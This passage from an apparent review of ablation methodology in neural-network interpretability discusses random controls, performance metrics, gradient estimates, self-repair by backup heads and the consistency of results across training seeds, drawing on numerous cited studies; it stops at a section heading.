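A control based on a single random draw can be badly unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after A B … A. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. Xu first used one draw per model and later added eight more.

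| Model | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after the original control | Mean of eight further controls | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

In Pythia 1B, the original control raised accuracy ninefold, and Xu found no consistent cause. Ablating the 11 induction heads reduced accuracy to 0%, so Li and Subramani's formula would give a necessity of 8.9 with the original control and 0.16 with the most harmful of the later controls. OLMo 1B's accuracy varied much less, but the model could hardly do the task. Its accuracy ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%, or 15 to 39 correct answers on 2,000 test sequences.

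In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) recommends at least five random draws of control heads when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one draw enough when the effect is small. But one draw isn't enough to tell whether its effect is typical. In Xu's test on OLMo 1B, ablating five target heads lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 32 points. The first control draw raised accuracy by 5 points, which suggested that ablating random heads did no damage. Across ten draws, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The target heads still did more damage than random ones, but the gap was smaller than the first draw suggested.

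On another task, continuing sequences such as days or months, ablating five chosen heads in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 38 points. Ten control ablations lowered it by 21.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so a 38-point drop was not unusual for that part of the network. Xu found that controls vary most in the earliest layers, which process the input for all later layers.

The standard deviation is itself a poor yardstick when a few draws do enormous damage. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets of neurons included ones the model relied on heavily, and that the spread kept growing as the number of draws increased. Ranking the target among the controls avoids the problem. With $N$ control drops $D_1, \dots, D_N$, the p-value is

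$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : D_j \ge D_{\text{target}}\}}{1 + N},$$

where # counts the controls that did at least as much harm as the target. The smallest possible value is $1/(N+1)$, so the number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. *Calibrated concept profiles* used 320 random sets to test neurons tied to 16 constructs. After correction for 16 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/16 = 0.003125, and 1/321 = 0.003115 only just meets that. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 constructs passed.

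*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) compares ablating chosen channels with ablating random ones in an image-denoising network. Ablating 140 chosen channels reduced a measure of the network's response to a visual illusion by 43.8%. Ablating random sets of 140 channels reduced it by only 4.7% on average over 500 sets, with a standard deviation of 12.6%. The p-value was 0.008, so a few random sets probably reduced the measure as much as the chosen channels did.

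Repeating an experiment with more training seeds does not add draws of the random control unless the random set changes too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared blocking chosen directions during fine-tuning with blocking random ones. It used the same random directions for all three seeds, and it acknowledges that this amounts to one draw.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

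Removing the same number of components can still disturb a network by different amounts. A few directions chosen at random from the thousands in a residual stream carry little of its activity, whereas researchers usually choose target directions because they are active. Removing the target directions may therefore do more damage than removing random ones only because it changes the activations more.

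Researchers can instead match the size of the change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control until the vector removed is about as long as the one removed for the target. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each target feature with five others that activate about as strongly. In that study, removing features tied to a single token did more damage than removing their controls, even among the weakest quarter of features, so activation strength alone does not explain the difference.

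*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares mean ablation with a control that disturbs the residual stream by the same amount at the same point. Mean-ablating a block replaces its output with its mean output, which changes the residual stream by the difference between the two. The control keeps the block's real output and adds the same difference with its channels shuffled. If both do equal harm, losing the block's information is no more harmful than a meaningless disturbance of that size.

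In MambaVision-T, real ablation and the control did nearly equal harm. Averaged over blocks, the extra harm from real ablation was between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, real ablation did up to 4.2 points more harm than the control. Part of this contrast arises because removing one MambaVision-T block did only 0.34 points of harm on average, compared with about 2 in DeiT-Small, so there was little damage that the lost information could explain.

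### Accuracy, loss and logit difference

The choice of performance measure can hide or exaggerate a drop in performance. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference $d$ is the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's. If these are the only two answers, the right one has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The model answers correctly whenever $d$ is above zero.

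Suppose a component adds 2 to $d$ on every example, and ablation removes exactly that contribution. The measured effect depends on where $d$ started:

| $d$ before and after ablation | Fall in probability | Rise in loss | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 1.6 points | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 → 1 | 22 points | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 → −1 | 46 points | 1.00 | 100 points |
| −2 → −4 | 10 points | 1.89 | 0 |

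*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) similarly warns that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy has the sharpest threshold because it changes only when $d$ crosses zero.

Accuracy can hide the effect of an intervention. Xu ablated five heads in OLMoE 1B-7B that attend to the wrong name in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still preferred the right name, but by a much smaller margin. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly reports that replacing activations could cut the logit difference by about half while changing almost no predictions.

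A low starting accuracy can hide a drop too. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) removed growing numbers of components from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On a task that required choosing a medical term's definition from five options, removing the 20 most accurate components reduced accuracy to chance, while removing random components lowered it more gradually. Targeted and random removal had similarly small effects when the models had to judge whether a term was jargon. Keng and Sun suggest that this second task is spread across many components. But the intact models scored only 58.8% and 53.1% on it, where guessing gives 50%, so neither kind of removal could have lowered accuracy much without making the models worse than chance.

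No single measure avoids all these problems. The logit difference measures only the gap between two answers. In OLMoE, some other word outscored both names on about 41% of prompts. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate its average. It can also rise just because the model has become less confident. In MambaVision, ablating some blocks lowered the probability of the correct class more than the shuffled control did, but had no comparable effect on that class's rank among the 1,000 classes. Reporting both accuracy and a continuous measure, for the target and the controls, reveals such cases.

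### When gradients and ablation disagree

Ablating every component separately takes a lot of computing in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as a component's output changes slightly. To estimate the effect of replacing output $o_k$ with $v$, one multiplies the gradient by the size of the change:

$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = (v - o_k)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k}.$$

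This extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete removal. Network B from the first section shows how it can fail. Its squared error and the gradient for path P are both zero, so the estimated effect of removing P is also zero. But removing P leaves $-0.10x$, which raises the squared error to 1.21. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between the original input and an altered one.

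Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient-based and ablation-based rankings of component importance in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had 16 attention heads and 4 MLP blocks. Ye tested them on lists longer than those in training, and chose a length at which accuracy was between 20% and 75% so that a drop could be measured. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 over nine seeds for reversal and 0.27 over ten seeds for sorting, with one sorting seed at −0.18. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar average correlations.

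Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, which is cruder than the formula above because it ignores how much ablation would change the output. The result is therefore weaker evidence against EAP-IG and RelP. But those two methods also find different circuits from each other. In Li and Subramani's study, the 2 methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task shared only 23% of the components found in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Gradient scores are useful for choosing which components to ablate, but the ablation still has to be done.

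Single ablations also have limits. In the sorting networks, removing one component with a large gradient but a low ablation rank caused an average drop of 3.1 points, while removing all such components together caused a drop of 43.8, so their large gradients were not entirely misleading. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, found a related problem in image classifiers. They ablated many random sets of components and fitted a score for each component to the results. These scores predicted the effect of new random ablations better than gradient estimates or the drops from removing components one at a time.

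### A 12-point drop under two controls

In an invented example, a network answers 80% of questions correctly. A researcher ablates four attention heads, all in the first layer, and accuracy falls to 68%. The researcher then runs 99 controls that each ablate four random heads from any layer, and 99 more that each ablate four other heads from the first layer.

| | Heads from any layer | Other heads from the first layer |
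|---|---|---|
| Drop from the target heads | 12 points | 12 points |
| Average drop from the control | 2 points | 12 points |
| Controls with a drop of at least 12 points | 0 of 99 | 52 of 99 |
| Necessity | (78 − 68)/80 = 0.125 | (68 − 68)/80 = 0 |
| p-value | 1/100 = 0.01 | 53/100 = 0.53 |

The 12-point drop from removing these four heads is strong evidence that they matter more than most heads across all layers. But removing other heads in the first layer typically causes just as large a drop, so the result is no evidence that these four do anything special within that layer. The network may still depend on all four.

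## When other components take over the removed one's work

If ablating a component barely changes performance, the component may have been idle, or later components may have partly compensated for its removal. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass and changes no weights, unlike recovery through further training. A later component may also have been cancelling the ablated component's effect all along, so the ablation did not change the output.

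*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes cancellation and self-repair using a minimal circuit. One component outputs a number $u$, the rest of the network adds something to it, and the sum is the final output. The table also includes an idle component for comparison.

| Component | Its output | Rest of the network, before → after ablation | Final output, before → after ablation |
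|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | $0$ | $u \to u$ | $u \to u$ |
| Cancelled | $u$ | $-u \to 0$ | $0 \to 0$ |
| Replaced | $u$ | $0 \to u$ | $u \to u$ |

Zero ablation causes no drop in any row. Telling the cases apart requires measuring what the component adds to the output and how the rest of the network responds to its removal.

### Direct and total effects

A transformer computes a token's logit from the final residual stream. It divides the stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length, and takes the dot product with a vector $w$ that belongs to that token. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too (leaving out constants):

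$$\text{logit} = \frac{w\cdot x_0}{S} + \frac{w\cdot o_1}{S} + \dots + \frac{w\cdot o_n}{S}.$$

The term $w\cdot o_k/S$ is component $k$'s direct contribution. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in that term alone, with $S$ and every other component's output held at their values from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the logit when everything after the component is free to respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The gap between them is the self-repair:

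$$\text{self-repair} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}.$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe an attention head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Negative self-repair for a head with a positive contribution means that later components did worse without its output.

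Measuring direct effect works best for late components. An early component mostly supplies information to later ones, so its direct effect can be close to zero even when removing it does great damage. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in the early layers of their model.

### Early findings

McGrath and colleagues resample-ablated each layer of a language model with 7 billion weights in turn, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which should make the total at least as large. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, for example, those of layer 20 contributed more. In the middle layers, such responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier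 researchers had suspected of teaching networks to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on a million tokens of ordinary text from its training data. Many heads showed self-repair, so the effect isn't confined to special prompts or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the ablation improved the prediction.

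### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

The best-documented case is GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Three attention heads, called name-movers, copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one only from 2.57 to 2.29.

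The heads' direct contributions to the margin changed far more:

| | Intact | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-mover heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows for heads don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The eight backup heads, which are usually said to take over, contribute about 1.1 more than before, but the other 133 heads together contribute about 1.2 more, mainly because they stop lowering the margin.

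McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain much of that change in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Two late heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of a word that has appeared in the text and that earlier components already predict. In "All's fair in love and", for example, such a head lowers the logit of a second "love". In the indirect-object task, these heads lower the logit of the right name. Without the name-movers, earlier components predict that name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to these two heads.

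Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the name-mover heads have already copied it. When the name-mover heads are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

### Repair through normalisation

Some repair involves no other head or neuron. Ablating a component usually shortens the final residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale $S'$ and all remaining contributions grow. If no other component responds, the total effect is

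$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{direct effect}).$$

If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, or 38%.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the normalisation scale shrinks also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Part of the network's apparent response is therefore a side effect of how the researcher removed the component.

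They also traced repair to individual neurons in late MLP blocks that normally lower the correct token's logit and lower it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt, so a model has no fixed set of repairing neurons.

### Joint ablation and interactions

If components can stand in for one another, removing them together should do more damage than their separate drops suggest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this on GPT-2 small:

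| Heads removed | Single drops added up | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together caused a drop 1.9 times as large as the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint drop was close to the sum of their individual drops.

An interaction measures this excess. Let $e(P)$ be the drop from removing component $P$, $e(B)$ the drop from removing $B$, and $e(P,B)$ the drop from removing both. Their interaction is

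$$I(P,B) = e(P,B) - e(P) - e(B).$$

Treating the name-movers as one component $P$ and the backups as another, $B$, gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Rearranging the formula gives the drop from removing $B$ once $P$ is already gone:

$$e(B \mid P) = e(P,B) - e(P) = e(B) + I(P,B) = 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02.$$

The same eight heads are worth 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 without the name-movers. If $P$ consists of two heads, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the decomposition gains further terms:

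$$e(B \mid p_1,p_2) = e(B) + I(B,p_1) + I(B,p_2) + I(B,p_1,p_2).$$

The last term is what the pairwise interactions don't explain. Larger sets add a term for every combination, but a researcher can get the total by measuring $B$ twice, with and without the set.

A positive interaction can come from redundancy alone, without self-repair. In network A from the first section, accuracy falls only when both paths are removed, so the interaction in accuracy is 50 percentage points. But the output is the sum of the two paths, and neither path changes when the other is removed, so the interaction measured on the output is zero.

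### Finding backups by ablating twice

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the idea into a search method. The researcher names a primary set $P$, such as the three name-movers, and scores every other component $u$ by how much its ablation effect grows once $P$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid P) - \mathcal{E}(u).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures an effect's size across the whole output, not only on two names. For each prompt, it is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model. An equal shift in every token's logit scores zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero. The search needs two ablations per candidate and no gradients.

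The argument for removing $P$ first is that measurements on the intact network can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let the output be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the signal the task needs. The primary component sets $q$ to 1, and ablating it sets $q$ to 0. The backup's activation $b$ is 1. An irrelevant component also has an activation of 1, but it appears nowhere in the formula.

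While $q = 1$, the backup's term is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same holds for the irrelevant component, so any score based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must be equal for the two. Once $q = 0$, the output is $z_{\text{base}} + b\,w$, so ablating the backup removes the signal, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

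This proves only that such scores can fail. Real backups are rarely completely dormant, and the argument doesn't cover measurements that relate a candidate to the primary component, such as the correlation between their activity.

### How well the search works

GPT-2 small is a test case because earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads in it. Success is measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

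| How the 141 candidate heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (the proposed score) | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing matched wrong sets | about 0.40 |
| Activity correlated with the name-movers', intact model | 0.93 |

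To build the matched wrong sets, the experimenters searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 closest to the name-movers in damage done, size of the change in the output, and depth in the model. Removing these trios did not reveal the backups, so the ranking was not caused by any disturbance of that size.

The table also shows that correlated activity, which can be measured without removing anything, did almost as well. Although 0.941 is high, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads. The known labels cover only this circuit. In wider tests on GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a separate measure of each head's repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

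To test whether the selected heads contribute to the repair, the experimenters ablated the name-movers and froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads could not respond. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the score's top eight lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, where the result varied widely. The selected heads therefore contribute to the repair. But a large drop from freezing is not enough to identify a backup. Freezing eight heads chosen by the best gradient score lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of them was a known backup.

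### Switched on, or no longer held back

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the primary component already influences the backup in the intact network, and that ablation only removes that influence. They dispute the idea that backups wake up when the primary component fails, which is how researchers often describe them.

They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value, $\lambda = 1$, through the midpoint between true and false, $\lambda = 0$, to the value for the opposite answer, $\lambda = -1$. If a backup switches on at some threshold, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responds in proportion, its contribution should follow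 a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later component contributes more to the right answer as the primary signal weakens. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. For the median direction, lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values to within 9% of the response range. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the rule, all with negative slopes.

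Data in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also support this view, although the paper describes heads as dormant. When the experimenters scaled the name-movers down in four equal steps, the extra drop from ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal and show no sign of a threshold, so "dormant" seems the wrong word for the known backups, at least on average. The evidence for a general rule is more limited, since most of it comes from one true-or-false task.

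A single ablation understates what the primary component was contributing, whether the ablation switches on a backup or stops the primary component from suppressing one.

### Repair in larger models

A drop that is small because of self-repair in one model may be large in a bigger one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the result of an ablation exactly into its parts:

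$$\text{drop in margin} = \text{lost direct contribution} - \text{less suppression} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalisation}.$$

They applied this to six Pythia models on the indirect-object task, removing heads that retrieve the right name. For comparison, they chose ablations that removed a similar direct contribution in each model. They then repeated the ablations while holding the main backup heads, or both these and the suppressing heads, at their intact outputs. Three of the six models show the range:

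| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in margin | Drop with backups held | Drop with both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ablation slightly improved the margin, so a researcher running an ordinary ablation study would have concluded that these heads were useless. Nearly the whole loss appeared once the other heads could not respond. In the largest model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that its suppressing heads were suppressing less to begin with, so there was less suppression to release.

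The largest model still had backup heads. The changes in its other heads' contributions added up to only 0.07, yet holding the selected backups fixed increased the drop by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that different heads' responses may partly cancel out, but have not tested this. They studied only one trained network of each size, so the trend could partly reflect differences between training runs.

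### Does the network depend on the primary component?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a perfectly repaired head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. There is a good case for each answer.

If dependence means that a network would do the task worse without a component's information, then GPT-2 small depends only slightly on the name-movers, because it loses 11% of its margin without them. This is the right answer for someone who wants to shrink the model or remove an ability from it, because the backups will still be there after the removal. This definition also doesn't require deciding which component "really" performs the task.

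The other answer is based on the intact model, where the name-movers directly contribute 2.52, nearly as much as the whole margin. Similarly, a hospital with a standby generator runs on mains power, even if its lights would stay on during a power cut. McGrath and colleagues suggest borrowing from the theory of actual causality, which covers what brought about a particular outcome as well as whether it would have happened anyway. As an explanation of how the model reached its answer, the 0.28 drop from removing the name-movers greatly understates their part.

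But the direct contribution can overstate how much the name-movers matter. Some of the 2.52 only offsets suppression that the name-movers cause, and none of the cancelled component's contribution reaches the output, which is the extreme case. It is safer to say that GPT-2 small uses the name-movers, depends little on them alone, and depends much more on the name-movers and backups as a group. About half of the margin remains when all eleven heads are removed, so the group is not the whole mechanism.

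In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) question whether a task has one primary mechanism. They searched GPT-2 small for small sets of connections that can do the indirect-object task with all other connections set to zero. Two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96. They conclude that redundancy is part of how the model normally works, not something ablation triggers.

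However, a set that can do the task alone is not necessarily a backup. Removing only the smaller set reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the larger set's connections were still in place. Either the larger set needed the 96 connections it shared with the smaller set, or the remaining connections interfered. The removal test therefore shows that the model depends on the smaller set, even though another set can do the task alone.

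## The same ablation in networks trained from different seeds

The same ablation can have different effects on copies of a network trained from different seeds. Keskin's spiking network is a clear example because its design defines the part to remove, which lets the researcher ablate the same part in every copy.

The network contains 2,000 recurrent neurons, which send signals to one another in loops, and 40 bypass neurons, which send signals only to the output. Keskin modelled the bypass neurons on Von Economo cells, large and fast-conducting cells in two regions of the human cortex. Every neuron accumulates input and fires a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. Both groups receive the same 100 input signals, but the bypass neurons respond faster, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds instead of 20. The task is to distinguish busy inputs, which fire 35 to 75 times a second, from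 quiet ones, which fire 5 to 25 times.

Keskin trained 20 of these networks from different seeds, set all the weights into and out of the bypass neurons to zero, and tested the networks again without retraining. Mean accuracy fell from 0.990 to 0.969, but almost none of the networks behaved like the average:

| Number of networks | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | at most 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.007 to 0.021 |
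| 1 | 0.369 (from 0.989 to 0.620) |

The network that collapsed accounts for almost nine tenths of the total drop in accuracy. The other 19 dropped by about 0.003 on average. Keskin describes 20% of the networks as dependent on the bypass neurons, counting the one that collapsed and three that made only 7 to 21 more errors per 1,000 examples. If dependence requires a drop of more than 0.05, only one network in 20 qualifies.

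Self-repair cannot explain why 16 networks were unharmed, because the recurrent neurons receive no input from the bypass neurons and fire exactly as before when the bypass neurons are silenced. In those 16 networks, the recurrent neurons' signals must already have been enough to produce the right answer. Keskin notes that the shared input makes the two groups redundant. Real Von Economo cells also project to deeper brain regions that get no equivalent input from other cells, so losing them might cause harm more often.

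The collapse is harder to interpret. The recurrent neurons in that network may carry too little information about the input. Or they may carry enough, but the output neurons may be tuned to work with the bypass neurons' usual signal as well. Bypass neurons probably fire less when the input is quiet, so silencing them could also push the output towards "quiet" on every input. Replacing their signal with its mean would help to separate these explanations, but Keskin only tried setting it to zero.

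### A ranking that held over five seeds

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, report much closer agreement between seeds. They trained a small transformer, with 16 attention heads across four layers, to recognise jets (sprays of particles produced in a collider) that come from top quarks. Five runs with different seeds performed almost equally well, with an average AUC of 0.9794 and a standard deviation of 0.0005.

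They then zero-ablated each head and measured the fall in the logit difference between "top quark" and "ordinary jet". Ablating head 1, the most important in the first layer, caused an average fall of 1.49, and ablating head 3, the most important in the second layer, caused a fall of 1.47. The standard deviations across seeds were about 0.05. The same six heads ranked highest in all five networks, though their order varied slightly.

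This agreement is surprisingly strong, because a head's number means nothing before training. All heads in a layer start from random weights drawn in the same way. The layer adds their outputs, so swapping heads 1 and 3, along with all their weights, would leave the network's output unchanged. If the five networks had started from independent random weights, the chance that the same one of four heads would lead the first layer in all of them would have been $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. The chance of such agreement in both layers would have been about 1 in 65,000.

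The most likely explanation is that the five runs shared their initial weights and the seed changed something else, such as the order of the training data. Rai and Ganguly do not specify what it changed. They take the stable ranking as evidence that their circuit isn't an accident of initialisation, but if the runs shared their initial weights, it shows only that the circuit survives changes to the rest of training.

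### One frozen head under five policies

What the seed changed also matters in *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026). Bektursun froze a single layer of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model trained on text, and trained a small control policy around it for a simulated robot task that involves moving cubes. Bektursun then ablated head 28 of that layer, which attends strongly to repeated words in English text and had also mattered when Bektursun used the model to copy strings of bits. The control was head 5 of the same layer, which attends much less to repeated words.

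The first policy completed 19 of 30 test episodes intact, 3 with the named head (head 28) zeroed, and 14 with the control head (head 5) zeroed. Zeroing the named head therefore reduced completions 3.2 times as much as zeroing the control. Bektursun then repeated the comparison with policies trained from five seeds. Zeroing the named head did more damage every time, but the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, with a mean of 1.82. The first policy had the highest ratio, and the other four averaged about 1.5.

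Gemma itself never changed, so head 28 is the same head in all five tests. The experiment therefore shows that different policies trained on one language model tend to rely on the same head, to varying degrees. It did not test whether a Gemma retrained from another seed would contain such a head.

The choice of control also inflates the ratio. Bektursun ablated each of the layer's 32 heads in the first policy, and the average head lowered success by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for the control and 53.3 for head 28. Three heads with output weights similar in size to head 28's lowered it by 45.6 on average, and using them as the control reduces the ratio to 1.2. In an earlier set of three runs, the policy trained from seed 2024 ended with a success rate of zero, yet the same seed is among the five that gave usable ratios, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

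Another of Bektursun's experiments suggests that retraining the parts around a frozen model can change which heads matter. The policy was a small interface around six Gemma layers, and the task was associative recall, which means retrieving the item that was paired with a given cue. In one trained version, ablating a single head raised the error rate by 0.097. In a sufficiency test, ablating that head and three others raised it only from 0.05 to 0.07. Bektursun concludes that retrained versions use equivalent routes through different heads.

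### Finding the corresponding head

A researcher who retrains the whole network has to decide which components to compare. Suppose two networks each have one head that copies names, head 3 in the first and head 5 in the second, and ablating that head lowers the score by 30 points in both. Comparing heads by number would show a drop of 30 points for head 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. This looks like a large difference between seeds, even though the two networks work in the same way.

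Keskin's experiment avoids this problem because the wiring separates the 40 bypass neurons from the rest and the ablation removes them all at once. Ablating a whole layer also avoids it. To ablate single heads or neurons, the researcher needs a rule for matching them across networks.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads between networks by their attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table showing how much each token in the prompt draws on each earlier token. Because its rows and columns correspond to the prompt's tokens, it can be compared directly between networks, unlike the entries of their internal vectors, which have no common meaning. They trained 26 designs of small language model, with 50 seeds for each design of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 seeds for each of two versions of GPT-2 small.

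The procedure starts from a head $h$ in one network, the anchor. For each of the $N-1$ other networks of the same design, it works as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same 100 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the attention pattern of $h$ and that of each head $j$ in the same layer of the other network. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with no overlap score 0.
3. Average each similarity over the prompts and keep the highest.

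The stability of the head is the average of these best matches:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne \text{anchor}} \max_{j}\ \text{sim}(h, j_n).$$

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models. Letting a head match a head in any layer of the other network raised the scores slightly without changing the pattern. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a score applies only to the kind of prompt used to measure it.

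Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from the matching rule. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single network and found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than those in the middle layers do. If all the heads in a layer are similar, any of them will have a close match in another network. A high score can therefore mean that a head resembles the others in its layer, rather than that training reliably produces a head with a particular specialised function.

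Attention patterns also don't show what a head does with the information it collects. In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads and the suppressing heads attend to the same name but push its logit in opposite directions. Matching heads by attention alone could therefore pair a name-mover head with a suppressing head.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected stability. Bali and colleagues trained each design with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, while perplexity hardly changed. The researchers suspect that large weights cause some of the instability. In all 18 designs with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to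 be less stable, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Two training methods that reach similar perplexity can therefore differ in how well a finding about one head holds in a network trained from another seed.

The study offers only limited evidence about ablation. Bali and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in the anchor network and compared the rise in perplexity with each head's stability. Within layers the correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, so the less stable heads in later layers seem to matter somewhat more. They did not ablate the matching heads in the other networks, so the study does not show whether removing heads that attend alike causes similar drops in performance.

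### Matching by the effect of the ablation

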